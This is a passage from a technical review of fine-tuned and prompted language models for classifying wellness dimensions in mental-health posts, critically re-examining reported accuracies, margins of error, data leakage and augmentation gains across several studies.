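| Causes of stress (SAD) | Sentences like text messages | 67.53 | 68.44 | +0.91 |

MentalRoBERTa was pretrained on Reddit posts, but there is no sign that this helps it more on Reddit datasets than on others. Compared with RoBERTa, its average change is about zero on the Reddit datasets and a gain of 1.6 points on the other three, and it did worse on the dataset drawn from r/SuicideWatch. Most of these test sets are small, so the individual differences could easily be due to chance. MentalBERT's results against plain BERT are also mixed. On the three depression datasets, its F1 was 2.3 points lower, 0.1 lower and 3.7 higher.

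The dataset in the last row is the closest to wellness dimensions, because its 6,850 sentences are sorted by the cause of the stress, such as work, school, money, health or family. Judging by recall, MentalRoBERTa classified 470 of the 685 test sentences correctly and RoBERTa classified 458. The gain of 12 sentences may be real, but it is small for eight days of extra training.

Pretraining on the wrong kind of text can make a model perform worse. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes, scored 75.4 on the eRisk depression data, 13 points below plain BERT. Doctors' notes about patients are evidently poor pretraining data for a model that has to classify Reddit posts people write about themselves.

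### GPT-3 and left-to-right models

GPT models generate text one token at a time, so each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In the post about isolation, BERT's vector for "isolated" can include information from the later sentence about loneliness, but GPT's cannot. Only the last token's vector draws on the whole post, so researchers can attach a classification layer there to classify the post. The restriction matters less when each post gets one label than it would if every word needed one.

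Devlin and colleagues compared BERT with the first GPT, which was the same size and almost identical apart from the direction of attention. BERT averaged 79.6 on a set of standard language tasks, and GPT averaged 75.1. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because BERT's pretraining included Wikipedia and GPT's did not.

GPT-3 came in four sizes, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci from smallest to largest. Garg tested all four to find the best balance between cost and accuracy. According to the paper, each model gives a probability for each of the four labels and predicts the most probable one, but the paper doesn't explain how the models learned to do this. The GPT-3 scores, like those of the encoders, are averages over ten rounds of training and testing, which suggests that Garg fine-tuned a separate copy of each size in every round.

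Researchers couldn't attach their own classification layer to GPT-3 because OpenAI never released its weights. OpenAI instead sold a fine-tuning service. A customer uploaded pairs of texts, here a post and the name of its label, and the service adjusted the model's weights until it tended to generate the label after the post. Prompting, by contrast, gives the model instructions without changing its weights. After fine-tuning, the model's ordinary next-word probabilities serve as label probabilities. Garg probably used this service. OpenAI has since withdrawn all four GPT-3 models, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

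As of 2026, encoders still have an advantage in speed and cost. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reports that a specialised classifier takes 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large language model that writes out its answer takes half a second to five seconds. The large model can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision, which adds up on a forum with thousands of posts a day.

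### The settings

Before training, researchers set the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights; the batch size, which is the number of posts used for each update; and the number of epochs, or passes through the training posts.

| Study | Models | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | BERT | 0.00002 to 0.00005 | 32 | 3 | – |
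| Garg | BERT, MentalBERT, PsychBERT and four others | 0.00001 | 16 | 10 | 256 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, PsychBERT | 0.00001 | 32 | 5 | 64 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | MentalBERT, XLNet | 0.00001 | 2 | 5 | 64 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | ERNIE, ClinicalBERT | 0.00001 | 1 | 5 | 256 |
| Shakeel and colleagues | BERT, DistilBERT, MentalBERT | 0.001 | 16 | 10 | – |
| Shakeel and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0.0003 | 4 | 10 | – |

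Garg tried five learning rates and chose the lowest. The second lowest was 0.0001, so Garg tested no rates in the range that Devlin and colleagues used. Garg also mentions training for 150 epochs, with early stopping after ten without improvement, which doesn't match the 10 epochs given as the final setting. The longer runs may have been part of the search.

Shakeel and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001 is 20 to 50 times what Devlin and colleagues used for fine-tuning. It is also ten times the highest rate in BERT's pretraining, which *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) gives as 0.0001. Adam, the usual method for updating the weights, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. With 990 training posts in batches of 16, Holistix's ten epochs make 620 updates, which could move a weight by up to 0.6 in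 total. Garg's settings make about 1,740 updates but could move a weight by less than 0.02. Most of BERT's weights are smaller than 0.1, so training at the Holistix rate could erase what the model learned in pretraining.

Yet Shakeel and colleagues report that MentalBERT did well on all six dimensions, with an F1 of 0.87 for vocational posts. A model that had lost its pretraining would be unlikely to score that high after training on about 105 vocational examples. Shakeel's team may have trained only the classification layer, for which a learning rate of 0.001 is normal, or the 0.001 may be a misprint. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by using two rates, 0.00001 for the encoder and 0.00003 for the new layers, which start from random values and need to change more.

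The description of the Holistix data split is also confusing. Shakeel and colleagues give a fixed split of 990 posts for training, 212 for validation (choosing settings) and 213 for testing, which add up to 1,415 rather than 1,420. They also report averages from 10-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, so it has no fixed test set.

Mohammadi and colleagues used different batch sizes for different models, so some models had far more weight updates than others. Their MultiWD training set has about 2,600 posts, so five epochs give BERT some 410 updates, MentalBERT 6,600 and ERNIE 13,100, all at the same learning rate. Smaller batches give noisier updates, so ERNIE's weights didn't necessarily move 32 times as far as BERT's, but a difference between two models in this study could still come from the batch size rather than the pretraining. They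 ran each model three times with different random starting points, which is useful because Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on small datasets was sometimes unstable.

The limit of 64 tokens hardly affects WellXplain, whose items average 24 words. MultiWD's posts probably average about 130 words, and 64 tokens hold only about the first 48 words, but the annotators labelled the whole text. If a post opens with a breakup and ends with a lost job, the model gets the label "vocational: yes" with an input that contains nothing about work. From that example it can learn only that breakups sometimes go with vocational trouble. The limit could have been higher, since BERT can take up to 512 tokens. *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* used all 512 with MentalRoBERTa.

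Mohammadi and colleagues single out ERNIE as the most promising model for practical use, but of the seven encoders, only ERNIE and ClinicalBERT could take 256 tokens. ClinicalBERT did not stand out, so the longer input can't fully explain ERNIE's results. Rerunning all seven with the same input length and batch size would show how much of ERNIE's lead comes from the model.

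## What the reported scores and gains mean

Garg tested 15 classifiers on WellXplain, and Shakeel and colleagues tested nine on Holistix. MentalBERT had the highest accuracy in both studies, though on WellXplain it tied with Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. The table gives the main results, starting with a program that always answers "social", the largest class.

| Classifier | Accuracy on WellXplain (four classes) | Accuracy on Holistix (six classes) |
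|---|---|---|
| Always "social" | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| BERT | 0.746 | 0.65 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | – | 0.69 |
| PsychBERT | 0.762 | – |
| DeBERTa (a later model of BERT's type) | 0.778 | – |
| MentalBERT | 0.781 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.781 | – |

Logistic regression, a much older method, looks only at which words a post contains, gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the dataset, and adds up a score for each label. On WellXplain it found 96% of the social posts, but its precision for that class was only 0.53. Given the size of the class, these figures imply that it labelled about two thirds of all posts "social". It found 38% of the intellectual and vocational posts and 32% of the spiritual and emotional ones, so its score of 0.60 comes partly from overusing the largest class.

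BERT gained nearly 15 points on this, and its recall was between 0.62 and 0.79 in every class. A perfect score is not a realistic expectation, because the students who made the labels sometimes disagreed with each other. Their kappa implies that one student's label matched the majority on about nine items in ten, so even MentalBERT did worse than a trained student.

### How much of a gap could be luck

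The same classifier would get a slightly different accuracy on a different set of test posts. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy p measured on n posts, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar posts. For an accuracy of 0.78 on 618 posts, a fifth of WellXplain, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 618) = 0.0167, so the margin is 3.3 points either way. On all 3,092 posts, it would be 1.5 points.

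The gap between two models' scores has a wider margin of error than a single score, because both scores vary. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

| Gap on WellXplain | Size in points | 95% margin with 618 test posts | 95% margin with 3,092 test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression to BERT | 14.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
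| BERT to PsychBERT | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| PsychBERT to MentalBERT | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| BERT to MentalBERT | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| MentalBERT to GPT-3 Davinci | 0.0 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

BERT's lead over logistic regression is much larger than both margins. MentalBERT's lead over BERT is larger than the margin only if Garg tested the models on all 3,092 posts. The other gaps are smaller than both margins.

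### Ten test sets or one?

Garg reports the WellXplain scores as ten-fold averages, which would cover every post and make the narrower margins apply, but the figures suggest that the scores cover fewer posts. With 3,092 test posts, each additional correct prediction would raise accuracy by about 0.0003. Garg's accuracies for the later models are much further apart: 0.7812 for MentalBERT and Davinci, 0.7795 for GPT-3 Babbage, and 0.7779 for DeBERTa and GPT-3 Ada. PsychBERT and ClinicalBERT also tie at 0.7617.

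A single test set of about 617 posts would produce accuracies in steps of 0.0016. Nine of the 15 accuracies equal a whole number of posts divided by 617, to within 0.0001, and the other six equal a whole number divided by 619. A figure would fit that closely by chance only about one time in eight. Garg therefore probably used one held-out fifth of the data, in which case the wider margins apply.

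Those margins are somewhat too wide, because the models classified the same posts and probably made many of the same mistakes. A comparison of two models therefore depends on how many posts only one of them got right. MentalBERT beat BERT by 21 or 22 posts, and chance would rarely produce such a lead if there were fewer than about 110 of these posts. That is possible for two such similar models, but Garg's tables give only each model's totals, not this count. PsychBERT was 12 posts behind MentalBERT, and for that gap the count would have to be below about 30, which is much less likely.

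For Holistix, Shakeel and colleagues describe both ten-fold averages and a fixed test set of 213 posts. The recalls reported for the six language models show that they come from the fixed test set. All 36 correspond to whole numbers of correctly identified posts in a set with 47 physical, 19 intellectual, 23 vocational, 64 social, 27 spiritual and 33 emotional posts, which add up to 213.

Logistic regression's reported recall of 0.15 for intellectual posts isn't possible on a test set with 19 such posts, because finding 2 of them would give 0.11 and finding 3 would give 0.16. Shakeel's team must have tested it on different posts, so its score of 0.52 isn't strictly comparable with BERT's 0.65.

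MentalBERT got 158 of the 213 posts right and BERT got 138. This gap of 9.4 percentage points is slightly larger than its margin of error of 8.7. MentalBERT beat DistilBERT by 10 posts, or 4.7 points, which is well within the margin of error.

All these margins cover only the choice of test posts. Different random starting points in training add more variation.

### Which dimensions the classifiers miss

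The overall accuracies hide large differences between dimensions. The next table gives recall on WellXplain.

| Class | Logistic regression | BERT | MentalBERT | GPT-3 Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Intellectual and vocational | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Social | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Spiritual and emotional | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

MentalBERT found 61% of the spiritual and emotional posts, so at that rate it would assign about 240 of the dataset's 621 such posts to another class. Its extra pretraining on mental-health forums didn't help with this class, since plain BERT scored 0.62. Larger models didn't help either, as the four GPT-3 sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.64.

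MentalBERT's lead over BERT comes almost entirely from the social class. MentalBERT found an additional 10% of the social posts, which make up 37% of the data. That adds about 3.7 points to overall accuracy, and the whole lead is 3.5. Its precision for social posts was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.87 for BERT. Together, precision and recall imply that MentalBERT labelled about 39% of posts as social and BERT about 33%. Some of the gain may therefore come from using the social label more often, which helps accuracy when that label is the most common.

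On Holistix, the published precision and recall are enough to work out the counts behind MentalBERT's scores.

| Dimension | Posts in the test set | Posts MentalBERT gave this label | Of these, correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 47 | 53 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Intellectual | 19 | 20 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Vocational | 23 | 25 | 21 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Social | 64 | 75 | 58 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
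| Spiritual | 27 | 19 | 12 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Emotional | 33 | 21 | 13 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| **Total** | 213 | 213 | 158 | | |

MentalBERT found only 13 of the 33 emotional posts. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.25 to 0.56, but even the top of that range would be poor. Spiritual and emotional posts make up 28% of the test set but account for 35 of the 55 errors. The model labeled 75 posts social when only 64 were, so some of the missed posts probably received that label.

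Garg avoided part of this problem by merging the two classes. Merging them on Holistix would help, but only partly. MentalBERT gave one of the two labels to 40 posts, while the test set has 60 such posts. Even if all 40 belonged in the merged class, its recall would be at most 40 out of 60, or 0.67, because at least 20 of the 60 posts went to the physical, intellectual, vocational or social class. That limit is close to the 0.61 on WellXplain, so the main difficulty is probably telling feelings apart from the things people have feelings about.

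The vocabulary fits this explanation. In the Holistix explanation spans, the most common words for the vocational dimension are "job" and "work", which rarely indicate any other dimension. "Feel" is among the most common words for the social, spiritual and emotional dimensions, with about 40 uses in each. "Anxiety" is the most common word for the physical dimension and the second most common for the emotional one. A person who writes about anxiety may mean a racing heart or a constant fear, and the post may not make clear which.

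These low recalls matter more than their share of the errors suggests, because the spiritual class in Holistix includes hopelessness and a lack of purpose, and "suicide" is among the most common words in its spans. A moderator who filtered by that label would miss more than half of the posts that annotators gave it.

### Does MentalBERT beat BERT?

The two studies above suggest that pretraining on mental-health text helps. Two other groups tested the same pair of models. Mohammadi and colleagues used WellXplain and MultiWD, and Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *MentalLaMA*, used ten mental-health datasets, including MultiWD.

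| Dataset | Study | Measure | BERT | MentalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WellXplain | Garg | Accuracy | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| WellXplain | Mohammadi and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Holistix | Shakeel and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| MultiWD | Yang and colleagues | Weighted F1 | 0.767 | 0.762 |
| MultiWD | Mohammadi and colleagues, cross-entropy loss | F1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiWD | Mohammadi and colleagues, Gambler's Loss | F1 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

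MentalBERT and BERT each score higher in three of the six comparisons. MentalBERT's biggest lead is on Holistix, the only dataset that doesn't come from Reddit, so training on the same forums can't explain it. The unusually high learning rate used for Holistix may explain it, since it may not have affected both models equally. The results therefore don't show that MentalBERT is reliably better than BERT at this task.

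In the two WellXplain rows, scores differ more between studies than between encoders. BERT scored 0.746 in Garg's study and 0.84 in Mohammadi's, and RoBERTa scored 0.748 and 0.86. Within each study, the seven encoders were no more than 5 points apart. Both teams tested on about 618 posts, so BERT's 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and luck in the choice of test posts is unlikely to explain the difference.

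One possible reason is that Mohammadi and colleagues describe a single 20% share of the data as their "test/validation set". Choosing settings on the same posts that give the final score makes that score too high, because it favors the version that happens to do well on those posts. The paper doesn't say whether they did this, and the effect is usually smaller than 9 points. The two studies also used different numbers of epochs, batch sizes and random splits.

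### What the 13% gain from ChatGPT amounts to

WellXplain has almost twice as many social posts as intellectual and vocational ones, so a classifier has fewer examples of the smaller class to learn from. Liyanage and colleagues tried to correct this by using language models to write more posts (data augmentation). In their abstract, they report improvements of up to 13.11% in F1 and 15.95% in MCC.

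The researchers set aside 180 test posts, 45 from each class, and kept the other 2,912 for training. They then added generated posts to the training data until every class had 1,094, the number of social posts it already contained. They added 399 physical posts, 518 spiritual and emotional posts, and 547 intellectual and vocational posts, doubling the last class, which had been the smallest.

To make a new post, the researchers gave a model the class name and one original post and asked for a similar post. The new post kept the original's label. They used a second prompt, with five worked examples, to generate a short explanation for the new post.

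The study compared six ways of generating the posts. Four used OpenAI models, and two used older methods. Easy data augmentation (EDA) replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words, and back-translation translates a post into another language and back. The study then fine-tuned BERT on the original data and on each of the six enlarged datasets.

| Training data | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test F1 | Test MCC |
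|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts only | 0.427 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.514 |
| Plus EDA | 0.498 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.518 |
| Plus text-curie-001 | 0.498 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.519 |
| Plus back-translation | 0.504 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.527 |
| Plus text-davinci-003 | 0.502 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.559 |
| Plus gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 0.499 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.581 |
| Plus gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.504 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.596 |

The 13.11% gain is relative. F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the difference of 0.08 is 13.11% of 0.61. The 15.95% gain is also relative, with MCC rising from 0.514 to 0.596. The body of the paper also gives gains of 2.99% in F1 and 1.47% in accuracy and describes them as gains over the original data, but they match the lead over the second-best method instead (0.69 against 0.67 in F1, and 0.69 against 0.68 in accuracy).

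BERT classified 113 of the 180 posts correctly after training on the original data and 125 after training on the best enlarged set.

| Class (45 test posts each) | Correct, original data | Correct, with gpt-3.5-turbo posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 32 | 34 | +2 |
| Intellectual and vocational | 14 | 22 | +8 |
| Social | 34 | 35 | +1 |
| Spiritual and emotional | 33 | 34 | +1 |
| **Total** | 113 | 125 | +12 |

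Eight of the 12 extra posts are in the class that the generated text doubled, where a real effect should appear. But 12 posts out of 180 is a small gap, 6.7 percentage points. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the gap's standard error would be about 5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

Both versions of BERT read the same 180 posts, so the better test is McNemar's, which counts only the posts that one version got right and the other got wrong. The totals fix the difference between the two kinds, at 12, but not their number:

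- If augmentation corrected 21 posts and spoiled 9, p is 0.04.
- If it corrected 30 and spoiled 18, p is about 0.11.

The gain is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the two versions differed on 30 posts or fewer, a sixth of the test set. Liyanage and colleagues call the gain significant, but they report neither a test nor the number of posts on which the versions differed, which a test would need.

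Liyanage and colleagues report the gain for whichever of the six methods did best on the test posts, which weakens the evidence because chance tends to inflate the best of six noisy scores. A standard correction divides the significance threshold by six, to about 0.008. The 12-post gain would meet that threshold only if the two versions differed on 18 posts or fewer. Such choices are usually based on validation accuracy, which would not have singled out gpt-3.5-turbo because back-translation tied with it at 0.504. The validation accuracies are also far below the test accuracies, which is odd because the validation posts came from the training data.

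The two ChatGPT rows probably come from the same model, because in the spring of 2023 OpenAI's name gpt-3.5-turbo referred to the March version, also available as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. The rows differ by two or three test posts, which suggests how much results vary when the same model is tested again.

There is still some evidence for the method. None of the six enlarged sets gave a lower test accuracy than the original data, and the three best came from the stronger language models. EDA balanced the classes just as well but improved the scores by almost nothing, so balance alone doesn't explain the gains. Liyanage and colleagues also measured how similar the generated posts were to the originals in wording, meaning and grammar. The ChatGPT posts were the least similar and gave the best scores, while the EDA and Curie posts were closer to the originals and gave the worst. They conclude that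 BERT learns more from varied examples than from near-copies, which is plausible, although the ranking depends on differences of a few posts.

The generated posts may mostly have made up for poor training of the baseline model, and someone with a well-trained BERT might gain much less from them. The BERT in the augmentation study found 31% of the intellectual and vocational posts in the test set before augmentation and 49% after it. Garg's BERT found 75% of that class, using the same dataset and no generated posts. Averaged over the four classes, recall rose from 0.63 to 0.69 with augmentation, while Garg's BERT reached 0.735 without it.

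### Why BERT has two very different scores on MultiWD

Garg and colleagues published the MultiWD dataset with a BERT baseline that had an F1 of 0.7669. Mohammadi and colleagues report 0.94 for BERT on the same dataset, or 0.95 in their appendix. Both teams fine-tuned BERT, so the gap doesn't seem to come from a much better method, as a gap this large normally would.

Yang and colleagues also report 76.69, and a match to the second decimal almost certainly means that both papers describe the same experiment. They call the figure a weighted F1 and list 2,624 posts for training, 250 for validation and 353 for testing, which is 54 fewer in total than the dataset contains. Their table also lists 2,441 yes-or-no test questions, six per post, which suggests a test set of about 407 posts. With 407 test posts, the total matches the dataset.

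An F1 score for yes-or-no labels depends on whether the average is plain or weighted, and on whether it counts correct "no" answers. Most answers are "no", so counting them can change the score a lot. In one of Mohammadi's runs, BERT had an F1 of 0.64 and an accuracy of 0.87, and an F1 weighted over both kinds of answer is usually close to the accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues don't state which average they used. Averaging probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because they also report an MCC of 0.92, which means that BERT agreed with the annotators on nearly every decision.

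Mohammadi and colleagues used the same set of about 656 posts for validation and testing, and they also reused the test posts for validation with WellXplain. Yang and colleagues list separate validation and test posts. This difference could explain part of the 17-point gap, but probably not all of it.

A random split of the cut-up posts could put fragments of one post in both the training and test sets, which could raise any score. This would explain the gap only if the dataset's makers had kept each post's fragments together and Mohammadi's team had not, and none of the papers describes keeping them together.

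When Mohammadi and colleagues retrained BERT with Gambler's Loss and still had it answer every post, its F1 on MultiWD fell from 0.94 to 0.64. They read this as a sign that the models are sensitive to the choice of loss. But the same change on WellXplain moved BERT's F1 only from 0.80 to 0.82, which suggests that something else also differed between the two MultiWD runs, such as how the code calculated the score. The fragments can't explain the drop if both runs used the same split.

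No source shows which of these is responsible. The 0.77 figure has better support, because Yang and colleagues got similar scores when they fine-tuned two other language models on MultiWD (0.764 for T5 and 0.772 for BART). A score of 0.94 is also surprising for a BERT that read only the first 64 tokens of each post. Mohammadi's team published its code, so another group could rerun it with the same posts, type of average and input length as the dataset's baseline.

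### Leakage from cutting up posts

Leakage means that a model picks up information about the test items during training. In these datasets, it most likely happens when collectors split one post into several items. Suppose they split a post about losing a job in a café. One item, "They closed the café in March", goes into the training data with the label "intellectual and vocational". Another, "The café was the only thing I was ever good at", goes into the test data. A model can get the second item right partly because it has already linked "café" with that label. The same link would push it toward the wrong label for a new writer who mentions meeting friends in a café.

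WellXplain is the most exposed of the three datasets to leakage, because its makers cut posts into the smallest pieces. Holistix has a similar problem where annotators split a compound sentence into two entries. If both entries kept the full sentence, the same words would appear under two labels. A model trained on one copy would tend to mislabel the other, so this kind of leakage would lower the score.

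The usual remedy is to put everything by one writer on the same side of the split. Only the people who collected the posts can do that, because the published files identify neither the writers nor the original posts. Others could search for pairs of items that share unusual words, but they would miss fragments that share none.

Anyone with the public files could avoid the problem by merging Holistix's six labels into WellXplain's four, then training a model on the Reddit items and testing it on the Beyond Blue ones, which come from another site and almost certainly from other writers. Garg expects a model trained on one platform to do worse on another, and this experiment would measure how much worse, though part of any drop would come from the two teams' different labelling rules.

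## How prompted large language models compare with fine-tuned ones

Fine-tuning a classifier on WellXplain takes about 2,500 labelled posts. A large language model such as GPT-4 can attempt the same task without any, because its developers have trained it to follow written instructions. To prompt the model, the user describes the task in ordinary words, adds a post and gets a label back.

### What a prompt contains

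Mohammadi and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label WellXplain posts. Their prompt, shortened and reworded, amounts to this:

> Read these definitions of the six wellness dimensions: [one to three sentences on each]. Then classify the post below. Answer 1 for physical, 2 for intellectual or vocational, 3 for social, and 4 for spiritual or emotional. After the number, give only the words in the post that mattered most for your answer. Post: [text]

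A prompt like this, with instructions but no labelled posts, is *zero-shot*. A *few-shot* prompt also includes some posts with their correct labels. Mohammadi's team tried between 5 and 40 examples per class, so their longest prompt contained 160 examples. At an average of 24 words each, those posts would take up about 5,000 of the 8,192 tokens that this version of GPT-4 could process at once.

The prompt puts the label before the evidence. GPT models generate text from left to right, so the evidence can't influence the label. *Chain-of-thought* prompting, which instructs a model to reason step by step, helps most when the reasoning comes before the answer. Mohammadi and colleagues decided against it because WellXplain's explanations are extracts from posts, not chains of reasoning.

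Adding examples to a prompt can improve a model's results more than adding instructions. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT sort short messages by the cause of the writer's stress, such as work, school or money. ChatGPT's weighted F1 was 54.1 out of 100 with a plain prompt and 52.9 with a request to reason step by step. It rose to 56.7 when the prompt also mentioned the emotions in the message, and to 63.6 when it included a sample answer for each cause, written by psychology PhD students. Small changes in the prompt's wording could also change ChatGPT's answers, and the examples made those answers more consistent.

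### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on WellXplain

Mohammadi and colleagues tested both models on 400 randomly chosen posts, using the versions available in 2023. The table gives their accuracy.

| Labelled examples per class | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Five examples per class raised GPT-4's accuracy by 10 points, more than the roughly 7 points that chance could easily produce with 400 posts. With 40 examples per class, GPT-4 did no better than with none.

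Its best score, 0.63, is close to the 0.60 that Garg's logistic regression achieved. Fine-tuned BERT scored 0.746 in Garg's study and 0.84 in Mohammadi's. The test posts differed but came from the same dataset, and a gap of 11 points or more is too large to attribute to the choice of posts.

GPT-3.5 was almost exactly as accurate as a program that always answers "social", but its errors were different. Its recall averaged 0.43 over the four classes, which is the average it would have if it correctly labelled every post in one class and 24% of the posts in each of the others. If that one class were "social", its accuracy would be about 0.52. If it were "spiritual and emotional", its accuracy would be about 0.39, close to the real figure. The "intellectual and vocational" class would fit equally well, but GPT-3.5 is more likely to have overused the emotional label because the posts came from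 a depression forum.

Mohammadi's team also fine-tuned two larger models on WellXplain. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model had an accuracy of 0.73, and MedAlpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already trained on medical text, had 0.68. Both were more accurate than prompted GPT-4 but less accurate than the encoders. The team concludes that medical training doesn't guarantee better results, but the two models differ in size and in their earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the medical text. Both also trained at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the encoders' rate, which may have lowered their accuracy.

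### Instruction tuning and MentaLLaMA

*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as a question with a written answer. The resulting model answers in words, and its developers hope it will also handle questions it wasn't trained on.

Yang and colleagues built MentaLLaMA by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA2. They gathered ten mental-health datasets, including MultiWD, which had labels but no written explanations. Experts wrote 35 sample explanations for each dataset. The researchers then gave ChatGPT each post with its correct label and a few of the samples, and asked it to explain the label. They used rules to convert the results into question-and-answer pairs. Each MultiWD post produced six pairs, with questions of the form "Does the [Aspect] mental wellness dimension exist in the post?" and answers that gave a yes or no and a reason. MultiWD supplied 15,744 of the 72,095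 training questions, or about 22%.

Scoring written answers takes an extra step, because a model may not state its label in the expected form. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, count unexpected output from their text-generating models as errors. Yang's team trained MentalBERT classifiers to identify the label each answer supported. These are the results on MultiWD.

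| Model | Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero-shot | 53.7 |
| GPT-4 | Few-shot | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT | Zero-shot | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT | Few-shot | 64.9 |
| MentaLLaMA-chat-13B | Instruction tuning | 75.1 |
| MentaLLaMA-chat-7B | Instruction tuning | 75.8 |
| BERT | Fine-tuning | 76.7 |

Instruction tuning closed nearly all of the gap between prompted large language models and fine-tuned ones. The larger MentaLLaMA has well over a hundred times as many parameters as BERT but did not outperform it, so the main reason to prefer MentaLLaMA would be the explanations it writes. GPT-4 did no better than ChatGPT, even with examples in its prompt.

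A more recent model, fine-tuned for *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025), rates texts on many wellbeing dimensions, including happiness, loneliness and purpose in life. It returns only the dimensions that apply, each rated low, medium or high. By contrast, Mohammadi's prompt for WellXplain requires one of four labels for every post and does not include a rating of low, medium or high.

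### Why prompting may lose on these labels

A fine-tuned model has trained on thousands of the annotators' decisions, while Mohammadi's prompt contains only the six definitions. The social definition doesn't mention loneliness or breakups, and the prompt has none of the rules in Garg's guidelines, which put a student's suspension from school under "social" and boredom from "9-5" under "intellectual and vocational". GPT-4 therefore had the definitions but lacked information about how the annotators had applied them, although Mohammadi and colleagues attribute its low zero-shot score to a lack of knowledge about the dimensions.

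A score on WellXplain therefore partly measures agreement with one team's conventions. If GPT-4 labelled the suspended student's post "spiritual and emotional", the answer would count as wrong.

Training also teaches a classifier how common each label is. A fine-tuned BERT can learn that "social" is the most likely label for an unclear post, whereas a few-shot prompt with equal numbers of examples of each class suggests that all four classes are equally common.

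The ten datasets in the MentaLLaMA study allow a rough check of this explanation. When ChatGPT was asked to explain the datasets' labels, it sometimes responded that a label was wrong. For each dataset, the table shows the share of labels ChatGPT accepted and BERT's lead over few-shot ChatGPT in points of weighted F1.

| Dataset | What the labels record | BERT | ChatGPT, few-shot | BERT's lead | Labels ChatGPT accepted |
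|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SID | Disorder (Twitter) | 88.5 | 44.0 | 44.6 | Under 70% |
| IRF | Interpersonal risk factors | 72.3 | 43.3 | 29.0 | Under 80% |
| Loneliness | Loneliness, yes or no | 83.9 | 58.8 | 25.1 | Under 80% |
| MultiWD | Wellness dimensions | 76.7 | 64.9 | 11.8 | Over 90% |
| SWMH | Disorder (Reddit) | 70.8 | 60.2 | 10.6 | Over 90% |
| Depression_Reddit | Depression, yes or no | 90.9 | 84.2 | 6.7 | Over 90% |
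| Dreaddit | Stress, yes or no | 78.3 | 75.4 | 2.9 | Over 90% |
| CLPsych | Depression, yes or no | 62.8 | 61.6 | 1.1 | Over 90% |
| SAD | Cause of stress | 62.7 | 63.6 | −0.8 | Over 90% |
| CAMS | Cause of depression | 34.9 | 44.5 | −9.5 | Over 90% |

ChatGPT trailed BERT by the most on the three datasets whose labels it rejected most often. The extreme case is T-SID, whose makers assigned the labels automatically. One of its tweets, about when to take a pregnancy test, is labeled PTSD. BERT can score 88.5 on such data by learning how the labels were assigned, information a prompted model doesn't have.

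MultiWD is in the middle. ChatGPT accepted most of its labels but was much worse at reproducing them by itself. Language models tend to accept an answer they are given, so the acceptance rate probably overstates real agreement. Some of ChatGPT's objections look justified, though. In one MultiWD post, the writer feels "all warm inside" after a cashier smiles, then goes home alone and wishes for a girlfriend. The dataset labels the post spiritual. ChatGPT rejected this label on the grounds that the post contains no search for meaning or purpose, which the dataset's own definition requires.

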